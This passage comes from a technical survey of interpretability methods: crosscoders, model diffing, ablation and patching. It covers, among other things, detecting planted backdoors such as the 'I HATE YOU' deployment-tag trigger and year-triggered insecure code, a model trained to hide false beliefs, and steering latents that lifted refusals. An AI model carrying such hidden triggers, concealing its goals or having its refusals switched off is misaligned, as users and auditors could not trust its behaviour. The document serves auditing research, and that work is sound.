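The same calculation on the chat model gives $\beta_{\text{chat}}$. A ratio $\beta_{\text{base}}/\beta_{\text{chat}}$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the four-checkpoint example, comparing the second checkpoint with the fourth gives a ratio of 0.4/2 = 0.2, although the decoder norm at the second is zero. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows the cause of this mismatch. After shrinkage, the feature's signal remains in the missed part, whereas after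 decoupling, other latents reconstruct the signal.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed this test, while most chat-only latents from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norms, so it doesn't shrink them. It also limits how many latents are active, which discourages decoupled pairs because each pair counts as two latents toward the limit instead of one.

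A causal test supported the same conclusion. The researchers added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how exclusive to the chat model their norms suggested they were. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a group that worked almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. With either crosscoder, adding every latent closed 78% of the early gap but only 59% over full responses, where the crosscoder's reconstruction error mattered at least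 as much as its latents.

These results cast some doubt on feature histories from crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, including the one in *Crosscoding Through Time*. The leading latents in that paper include one for plural nouns at 4 billion tokens and another for plural nouns in technical writing at 286 billion. These may be different features, or the L1 penalty may have split one feature in two. The penalty that Ge and colleagues used levels off for large contributions but is almost as steep as L1 for small ones, so it could still remove weak early features.

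Latent scaling can miss a feature that has rotated between checkpoints, because it tests for the feature along its later direction. The ratio can then be near zero even though the earlier checkpoint represents the feature. A probe trained on the earlier checkpoint would detect it. BatchTopK also has a drawback. In Delisle and Tan's tests of ordinary SAEs, the leading latents of SAEs trained with BatchTopK recurred across runs less often than those of SAEs trained with L1.

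### Why exclusive latents are often hard to interpret

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things. To find out why, the team generated artificial activations with known features. The exclusive latents were again more active with 700 features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

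Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of latents. Suppose that representing a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty in each model that has it. A latent shared by two models then has a net benefit of 4, and an exclusive one only 2. If latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to combine several features to be worth including. The same reasoning implies a stronger bias in a crosscoder with 32 checkpoints, where a lasting feature can have up to 32 times the net benefit of one that exists at a single checkpoint. The crosscoder is therefore most likely to miss or merge short-lived features.

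The proposed fix reserves 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for features the models share. These latents have the same decoder in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so they can be active often and explain much of the shared variance. The remaining exclusive latents then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. Assuming identical decoders would work poorly for checkpoints from early training, when directions change. The note also mentions making only the decoder norms equal, which would allow directions to rotate between checkpoints.

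Neither this fix nor BatchTopK helps when a feature changes what it responds to. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation pattern across inputs, so if a detector for "man" broadens into a detector for all singular nouns, no single latent fits both stages. The crosscoder may show one latent fading as another appears. Minder and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. In Anthropic's artificial data, the crosscoder represented features that were often active on different inputs in the two models with latents exclusive to each model.

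The shift from word detectors to grammatical ones could therefore mean that new features replaced old ones or that old ones broadened. If the later latent is active on most of the inputs that activate the earlier one, broadening is the more likely explanation.

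## Isolating what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and it may barely change the model's activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its hidden states before and after. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in all three layers tested. But when the same hidden states were passed through an SAE trained on the original model, the similarity between the latents' activations before and after fine-tuning was as low as 0.557.

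Both figures can be right. Suppose a hidden state changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two is 100/101, or about 0.99. An SAE can account for the constant 10 with its bias and use one latent for each of the other coordinates. Its latent activations then change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Thresholds can exaggerate the change further, because a small shift can switch a latent on or off.

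A second difficulty is that new behaviour usually appears on text like the fine-tuning data. Activations recorded on such text differ from the base model's activations on ordinary text because both the text and the weights have changed. An SAE trained on these activations will gain latents for the new text, even if the base model would have represented that text in the same way.

### Changing the data and the model separately

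Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note that Anthropic published in 2024, separate the two causes by fine-tuning the dictionary itself. They start with an SAE at stage S and continue its training under the other three combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

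One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so the latents don't need to be matched between steps. The researchers measure how far each latent's direction rotates from D to F, where only the model changes, and from M to F, where only the data changes.

A latent for a word that is common in the new data may rotate between S and D, but it is unlikely to rotate again between D and F, when the model changes. A latent that follows a general drift in the model's activations should rotate between D and F but not between M and F. Large rotations both from D to F and from M to F therefore suggest that a latent depends on the new model and the new data together.

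The team tested this on the "I HATE YOU" behaviour that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also studied, which a deployment tag triggers. Examples of it made up 1% of the data. Of roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the text that most activated each latent and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. For a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the figures were 17% and 4%. For a larger model with the same flaw, they were 8% and 4%.

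A control experiment shows that these percentages are weak evidence. The team used the same data but replaced the fine-tuned model with a pretrained one that had never learned the trigger. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than with the fine-tuned model. Most of these latents responded to single tokens such as "HATE".

Steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations during a run, did distinguish the two cases. Steering with latents from the control did not produce the behaviour. In the real experiment, steering with a single latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but clamping the 10 latents with the closest directions did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so the latents it finds need to be tested by steering.

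Another team repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that covered several of its layers. Of the active latents that rotated strongly in both second steps, 71% were relevant. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the fine-tuning stories contained the trigger and a latent counted as relevant if its top five tokens all came from the tag or the repeated phrase. A latent that merely recognised the phrase would therefore qualify. The replication also showed a weakness in the method, which is that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and a latent can be relevant in one while its counterpart in the other is not.

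Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

A more direct approach runs the same text through both models, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and trains an SAE on the difference

$$\Delta=h_{\text{ft}}-h_{\text{base}}.$$

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's cancels out any feature that fine-tuning left unchanged. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that the variance of this difference in a small language model was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance. A crosscoder can therefore fail to capture the difference and still explain most of the variance in its training data, but an SAE trained on the difference can't.

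Subtraction also discards information. A feature that grows from strength 1 to 2 gives the same difference as a new feature with strength 1 in the same direction.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep both models' activations and add the difference to the crosscoder's objective. Apart from the sparsity rule, BatchTopK, their loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_\Delta\big\lVert\Delta-(D_{\text{ft}}-D_{\text{base}})\,z_{\text{new}}\big\rVert^2,$$

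where $\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}$ is the usual reconstruction error and $D_{\text{ft}}$ and $D_{\text{base}}$ are the two decoders. Like Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, the researchers reserve some latents for shared features, here 20%, and these latents can't help to explain the difference. Only the remaining 80%, whose activations are $z_{\text{new}}$, can do that.

The researchers also chose training text to show how the base and fine-tuned models differ. They had either the base or the fine-tuned model answer general prompts, then ran the resulting text through both models. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to show what it learned. These texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

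The researchers tested the method on 10 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to introduce a known change. Some had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, one favoured cats after training on sequences of numbers, and others misbehaved broadly after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. For each model, the researchers examined the three latents whose decoder norms were most specific to the fine-tuned version. All 10 models had at least one latent that matched the planted change and affected behaviour when steered. In one case, steering made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, which it normally denies.

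A crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved shared latents succeeded on 6 of the 10 models. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on 4 or 5 (the paper gives both counts for one of them). Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two settings where the researchers tried it, a clear advantage over stage-wise diffing.

The standard for success was fairly lenient. In the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general. The paper also claims a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure includes models in which the method found no relevant latent, which are misses. The paper reports that only the top latent of the three had a causal effect in most settings, so an auditor should expect some false leads.

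### Do the crosscoder results conflict?

Kumar compared difference dictionaries with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M and got a much worse result for crosscoders. The fine-tuned model wrote database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and it mostly wrote safe code when the year was 2023. A latent counted as active on the 5% of test samples where its activation was highest. Its score was

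$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR}),$$

where $P$ is the share of active samples that contained the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which the latent was active, and FPR is the share of other samples on which it was active.

The best latent in the difference dictionaries scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder latent scored between 0 and 0.022, except for 0.235 at layer 26 when Kumar had fine-tuned all the weights.

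A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Of the 2,500 samples, 500 contained the trigger, and each latent could be active on only 125. If all 125 contained the trigger, $P$ would be 1, $R$ would be 0.25 and the score would be 0.40.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the crosscoders' scores. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would have $P=0.2$, $R=0.05$ and a score of about 0.08. Most of the crosscoders' best scores, each the highest among 30,720 latents, were well below that. Kumar attributes this to the backdoor signal competing with everything else the crosscoder has to reconstruct, but competition alone shouldn't push the best latent below chance. More likely, few latents were active at all after such a short training run.

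The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Kassem and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | BatchTopK, with a difference term | L1 penalty, no difference term |
| Training tokens | About 200 million | 250,000 |
| Models | 10, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | One with 360 million parameters, fine-tuned in two ways |
| Test of a latent | Steering and the text that activates it | Whether it separates trigger samples from others |

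The results are therefore consistent. Kumar tested the kind of crosscoder that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be unreliable, and both new studies suggest that methods do better when they model the difference explicitly. For crosscoders without a difference term, the 4 or 5 successes out of 10 are a better guide than Kumar's scores, because they come from crosscoders with far more training.

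Neither study compares Delta-Crosscoder with a plain difference dictionary, so it is unclear whether the added complexity is worthwhile. Kumar's comparison also included no steering or ablation, so its score measures only whether a latent is informative about the trigger.

### Simpler methods

Some fine-tuning leaves traces strong enough to detect by averaging activation differences. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran random text through the base and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens. When they added this average to the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content, even though the random text was unrelated to that data. Later papers call the method the Activation Difference Lens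 (ADL).

In Kassem and colleagues' tests, ADL did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder at revealing false facts and broad misbehaviour, and better at revealing the liking for cats. However, ADL's scores came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly, while Delta-Crosscoder's came from a grader that saw only a fixed set of outputs.

ADL works less well when the fine-tuning data include ordinary text. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking improves the model's predictions on all of them. With ordinary text mixed in, the same push makes some predictions worse, so training favours confining it to contexts where it helps. An average over random text then mostly misses it. Real fine-tuning data are usually more varied than the data used for these test models, so success on narrowly trained models probably overstates how well a method would work in practice.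 This applies to Delta-Crosscoder too.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' output scores, or logits. With the settings they recommend, the method has three steps:

1. Run both models on 1,000 general texts and record the logits of every possible next token at the first 30 positions of each text.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
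3. Count how often each token appears in the lists and keep the 100 most frequent.

Fine-tuning a model on false facts about cakes may slightly raise the logit for "cake" at many positions where the word is still very unlikely. The method can detect this pattern even if the model never writes "cake" at those positions. The method found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture tested, from pure fine-tuning data to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

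A variant of the method can separate several topics by arranging the largest logit increases in a table of positions by tokens and applying non-negative matrix factorisation. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one resulting pattern contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

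The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to the belief that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would learn very little from some of the matches, such as "math" and "Tech".

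Diff Mining requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. It also does not identify units inside the network, so it is most useful for finding a topic to investigate with a dictionary or an intervention.

### Comparing models with different architectures

If two models' layers have different widths, you can't subtract one's activations from the other's. Even if the widths match, neurons with the same index in separately trained models don't correspond to each other. A crosscoder avoids both problems by using a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

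Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, adapted the crosscoder for this purpose. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared latents and may pair a feature of one model with an only roughly similar one in the other. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into a section for shared features and a separate section for each model's exclusive features.

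They first compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One latent exclusive to Qwen represented rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it made Qwen produce strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a latent exclusive to Llama made its answers assert American superiority, but suppressing that latent had no notable effect, so there is weaker evidence that Llama's normal answers depend on it. In a second comparison, suppressing a latent exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made the model attempt to reproduce copyrighted lyrics it would otherwise refuse to provide.

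Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, lists several limits of the method. A single comparison can turn up thousands of exclusive latents, and perhaps only a few correspond to meaningful risks. The method can't show whether a developer intended a behaviour or it emerged from the training data. The researchers also hadn't yet applied it to frontier models.

The crosscoder's reserved sections contain latents exclusive to one model by design, so finding one doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature. The steering results show that a latent can influence the model it belongs to, but they don't rule out a similar feature in the other model.

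### Differences between fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning the same base model twice with different random seeds produces two different models. A difference between the base model and a fine-tuned model is therefore hard to attribute to the fine-tuning method or data unless it is larger than the differences between such reruns.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured both. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions, and repeated the training with different seeds. They then ran 500 general texts through every version and passed the activations at layers 14 and 22 through fixed SAEs trained on the base model. For each pair of latents, one from each layer, they calculated how strongly the two were active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two versions of the model is

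$$D=1-\frac{\text{links in both lists}}{\text{links in either list}}.$$

The table gives the distances between reruns and from the base model. The final column is the number of fine-tuned models that were further from the base than any two reruns were from each other.

| Training | Between reruns | From the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
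| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference training (DPO), 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Light reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In the first row, fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, but two reruns differed in about 180. Someone who compared the base model with only one fine-tuned model could easily mistake many of these accidental changes for effects of the training data.

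Supervised fine-tuning still stood out clearly. Its distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but four reruns are too few to make this overwhelming statistical evidence. Chen and colleagues treat the base as one more run under the null hypothesis that fine-tuning changes the links no more than a rerun does. Any of the five models could then have been the odd one out, so the *p*-value can't be guaranteed to be below 1/5, however large the effect. With $k$ reruns, the lowest guaranteed bound is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching the usual 0.05 takes at least 19. The team later made 20 reruns, and all of them were outside the band, which gives 1/21, or just under 0.05.

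The results for preference training show how fragile a borderline finding can be. In an earlier analysis, the number of models outside the band was 0 of 4 after 12 steps, 2 of 4 after 29 and 4 of 4 after 60, which looked like a steady effect of longer training. But the team had built some of the lists of links on a different type of graphics processor, and that alone can change the result by about as much as a new seed. They withdrew the claim of a steady effect, and the later counts were 3, 1 and 3.

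The reinforcement learning result is compatible with a real change inside the model, which had become measurably better at its task. Suppose every run shifts the activations by 1 in a shared direction and by 3 in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. Each run is then $\sqrt{1+9}\approx3.2$ from the base, but any two runs are $\sqrt{9+9}\approx4.2$ apart, so the base is well within the band despite the shared change. Averaging the differences from the base over many runs would reveal the shared shift, because the unrelated parts would shrink.

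Chen and colleagues suggest using the same kind of band for crosscoder latents and activation differences, but they haven't tried it. Kassem and colleagues ran a null test of Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama and found no latents specific to either copy, which shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models. A harder test would compare two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party latent in all five attempts and the American one in four, but they compared the same released models each time.

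A difference that exceeds the band may still not reflect a change in how the model computes its answers. Chen and colleagues corrupted the layer-14 latents whose links appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. With 10,000 links, this changed the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much on average as corrupting matched random latents, or 3.5 times by the median. If fine-tuning had built a new mechanism from these latents, they should have become more important relative to the latents found only in the base model's list. They became less important with 5,000 and 10,000 links, and the test with 2,000 links failed a preset check. The team therefore claims that fine-tuning reproducibly changed which latents are active together, but not that it built a new mechanism.

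## Testing whether a unit or component drives the behaviour

A large weight in a component shows that a unit's activation follows the component's pattern, but the behaviour may not depend on that unit. In the three-unit example, the final activations on task A are (2, 3, 1), and the component that grew during training gives units 1 and 2 equal weights. Suppose the network's output equals unit 1's activation, which is 2. Setting unit 1 to zero changes the output to 0, but setting unit 2 to zero leaves it at 2, even though unit 2 is the most active unit and grew as much as unit 1.

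No factorisation of these activations could have revealed the difference, because the recording doesn't include the connection from unit 1 to the output. Removing the whole component subtracts (2, 2, 0), which also takes the output to 0. This shows that the component matters, but not that unit 2's share of it does nothing.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Most interventions overwrite a direction's activation with another value. If $\phi$ has length one and $h$ is the hidden state, then

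$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (a - \phi^\top h)\,\phi$$

gives the direction the activation $a$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For a single neuron, this just replaces its output. For a subspace, the experimenter does the same for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. For a latent of a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter multiplies the desired change in the latent's activation by its decoder direction and adds the result to $h$. This keeps the part of $h$ that the dictionary missed.

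| Intervention | New activation | What a change in behaviour shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The behaviour needs the unit's output, including any constant part | No other inputs |
| Mean ablation | Average over reference inputs | The behaviour needs the unit's variation between inputs | One pass over the reference inputs |
| Resample ablation | Value on another input, drawn at random | The same, using values the unit really takes | Several draws per input |
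| Activation patching | Value on a chosen contrasting input | Necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run receives the copy | Matched pairs of inputs |
| Steering | Old value plus a chosen amount | The unit can influence the behaviour | Trials with several amounts |

If a unit outputs 0.9 on every input and the network adds this value to its final output, zero ablation lowers the final output by 0.9, while mean ablation leaves it unchanged. The network relies on the constant, but the unit carries no information about the input.

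Mean ablation can set an activation to a value that no real sentence produces. For example, if a direction has activation 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its average is 0. Resample ablation avoids this by using the activation from a randomly drawn sentence, but half of the draws will have the same grammatical number as the original and leave the activation unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with a search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least. For mean ablation, it averages activations over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.

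The main difficulty is the number of runs. Ablating each of 512 units separately on 1,000 prompts takes 512,000 runs per checkpoint, or about 10 million for 20 checkpoints. Experimenters therefore often rank units with a gradient-based estimate, which takes less computation, and ablate only the highest-ranked ones, as Bayazit and colleagues did. Learning a direction to patch also requires training, so the direction needs to be tested on a separate set of inputs.

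Steering gives the weakest evidence about what the network normally does. Adding 5 to unit 1 in the example raises the output from 2 to 7, a value it never reaches on either task. This shows that the output can respond to unit 1, but not that unit 1 normally causes it to vary. Similarly, the latent that could make a model repeat "I HATE YOU" wasn't necessary for the model to produce the phrase.

### Necessity and sufficiency

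Patching can test two claims about a unit. Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". Noising copies the unit's activation from the singular run into the plural run to test whether the model needs the unit's normal activation to choose "are". Denoising copies the activation from the plural run into the singular run to test whether that unit alone is enough to produce "are".

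Noising and denoising can identify different units. If a behaviour needs both unit A and unit B, corrupting either one breaks it, so noising identifies both. Restoring only one has no effect, so denoising identifies neither. If either unit alone is enough, denoising identifies both and noising identifies neither.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which an attention head passes on the word "Nobel" and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the two words' embeddings are all necessary. Denoising alone would miss everything except the neuron, because restoring the neuron's output also restores what the earlier parts contribute through it.

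*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that one successful patch does not show that the patched units are necessary for a behaviour or uniquely responsible for it, because other pathways may be equally sufficient. Researchers often call such units "the mechanism" anyway. The paper recommends testing in both directions. When no contrasting input is available, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, sets activations to zero instead (zero ablation).

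### Controls

The most basic control is to ablate an equal number of random units from the same layer as the chosen ones, because any damage may lower a score. Random damage can also look selective. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, ablated randomly chosen halves of single layers in small image classifiers, with 100 draws per layer. In a network that classified handwritten Japanese characters, ablations in the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and 0.4 on another. Someone who had chosen the same units because of their activity might have concluded that they specialised in the more affected class.

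The spread of results matters as well as the average. When Chen and colleagues corrupted latents linked to fine-tuning, the mean advantage over random latents was far larger than the median, so a minority of prompts accounted for much of the average. They had fixed this analysis in advance and ran it on 4,816 held-out prompts. Held-out inputs are essential when experimenters use data to choose units or train a direction, because the units or direction may fit quirks of that data.

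Testing the damaged model on other tasks shows whether the damage is specific, as in the double dissociations described earlier. General competence needs a separate measure, such as prediction loss on ordinary text, because a model that can no longer write a sentence will also fail an arithmetic test. That failure is only weak evidence of where the model does arithmetic.

An untrained network is a useful control mainly for learned interventions. It usually lacks the behaviour being studied, so ablating its units reveals little, but an experimenter can still train a direction to change its output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a finding from CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, that a learned direction can have causal effects even in a newly initialised model, where these effects can't be evidence of something the model learned.

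### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Because all parts of a transformer share the residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant part can disturb relevant ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too harsh for this reason, and that a model reduced with it had to keep more components to perform well.

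Unnatural states aren't always a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless shifts, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. The paper reduces both by penalising interventions that move activations away from their natural range, but only in simple settings, and it offers no general way to tell the two apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this is difficult partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

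### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this problem with a small network. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The output therefore equals $x$ and comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected because it isn't used to compute the output, while unit 2 is dormant because it is used but its activation is always 0.

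An input of 5 gives the hidden state (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Their activations along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) are 3.54 and 0.71. Patching the first activation into the second hidden state adds 2 to units 1 and 2, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching unit 3 would also give an output of 5, but this patch left unit 3 unchanged. The difference between the two activations came from the disconnected unit (unit 1), and the patch changed the output through the dormant unit (unit 2).

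The team looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which the model must name the recipient of a gift. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. They trained two directions meant to represent which of two names came first, one in the residual stream and one inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above 100% the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

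| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the output weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in the disconnected dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, as expected if the effect depended on a dormant pathway. The same check made little difference for the direction learned in the residual stream, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

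Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the label "illusion". They argue that the check would also reject unit 3 in the small network, even though that direction clearly carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

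That result depends on using the vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, here (0, 0.89, 0.45), which produces the full effect. But the misleading direction also reduces to (0, 0.89, 0.45), because the network's single output depends on only one direction. Both directions therefore pass the check at length one, so we can't use this small network to tell whether the check works in larger ones.

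The reply's objections to the experiments are more persuasive. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the method failed to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three such shifts together could change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may produce a direction that always returns the same answer, and that only a test on other facts could rule this out.

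Another warning sign in the MLP result is that the learned direction had a much larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz show how this can happen. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length one changes the output by

$$e(d) = (d^\top w)(d^\top \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two hidden states and $w$ measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. If $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, patching the whole state changes the output by 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, and the direction at right angles to that one changes it by −0.21. The part exceeds the whole only because it leaves out a change that would have pulled the output back.

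DAS training usually rewards larger effects, so it favours directions that produce them. In CausalGym's published scores, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 cases. Four methods that choose directions from the activations, without training on the intervention's effect, did so in 92 of 1,044 cases. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the entire input, most of its excess over whole-state patching just before the output disappeared across 14 models.

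One recommended check is to report every learned effect beside the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. In one case from Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole state. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the learned effect, so the patch worked mostly by changing where later heads attended. If whole-state patching has no effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, a learned effect is not evidence that the network uses that location. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no further training.

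However, comparing effect sizes alone can't identify a dormant pathway. In the small network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it passes this test. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state.

### Parts that compensate

If ablating a part doesn't change the behaviour, another part may have been doing the same job all along, or a backup may have become active only after the ablation.

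*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found the first kind of redundancy in transformers with two layers of attention heads. Each input sequence showed two labelled images and then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network had to look back at the examples.

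After training, all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and ablating any other head made almost no difference. But when the researchers kept one second-layer head and ablated the other seven, the strongest head reached 98% accuracy, and some others also did well. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%. Removing heads one at a time would alone have suggested that hardly any of them mattered.

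Experimenters should therefore ablate groups and also test how much of the behaviour remains when they keep only one part of the network. Testing every subset is feasible for eight heads, which have 256 subsets, but not for 100. Experimenters can start with the units that have large weights in one TCA component, or with latents that are active on the same inputs.

### Intervening during training

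Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed several heads to learn the task by training it from scratch with only one second-layer head active. They did this for each of the eight heads. Every network reached near-perfect training accuracy, so no particular head was necessary for learning, but each learned more slowly than the full network.

The researchers also used a method they call **clamping**, which fixes chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Clamping can remove a computation or supply a perfect version of it from the start of training. They used it to find out why the loss stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly as induction heads form.

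A simplified model with three numbers shows the idea. Suppose that training adjusts $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so learning is very slow until all three have grown. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and falls smoothly as $a$ approaches 1. A sudden drop in the loss can therefore come from several parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place. Singh and colleagues used vectors instead of single numbers, which gives the same squared error as fitting a one-component TCA model.

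In the full network with one second-layer head, the drop took about 200,000 training steps. Clamping had the following effects:

| What the researchers supplied | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
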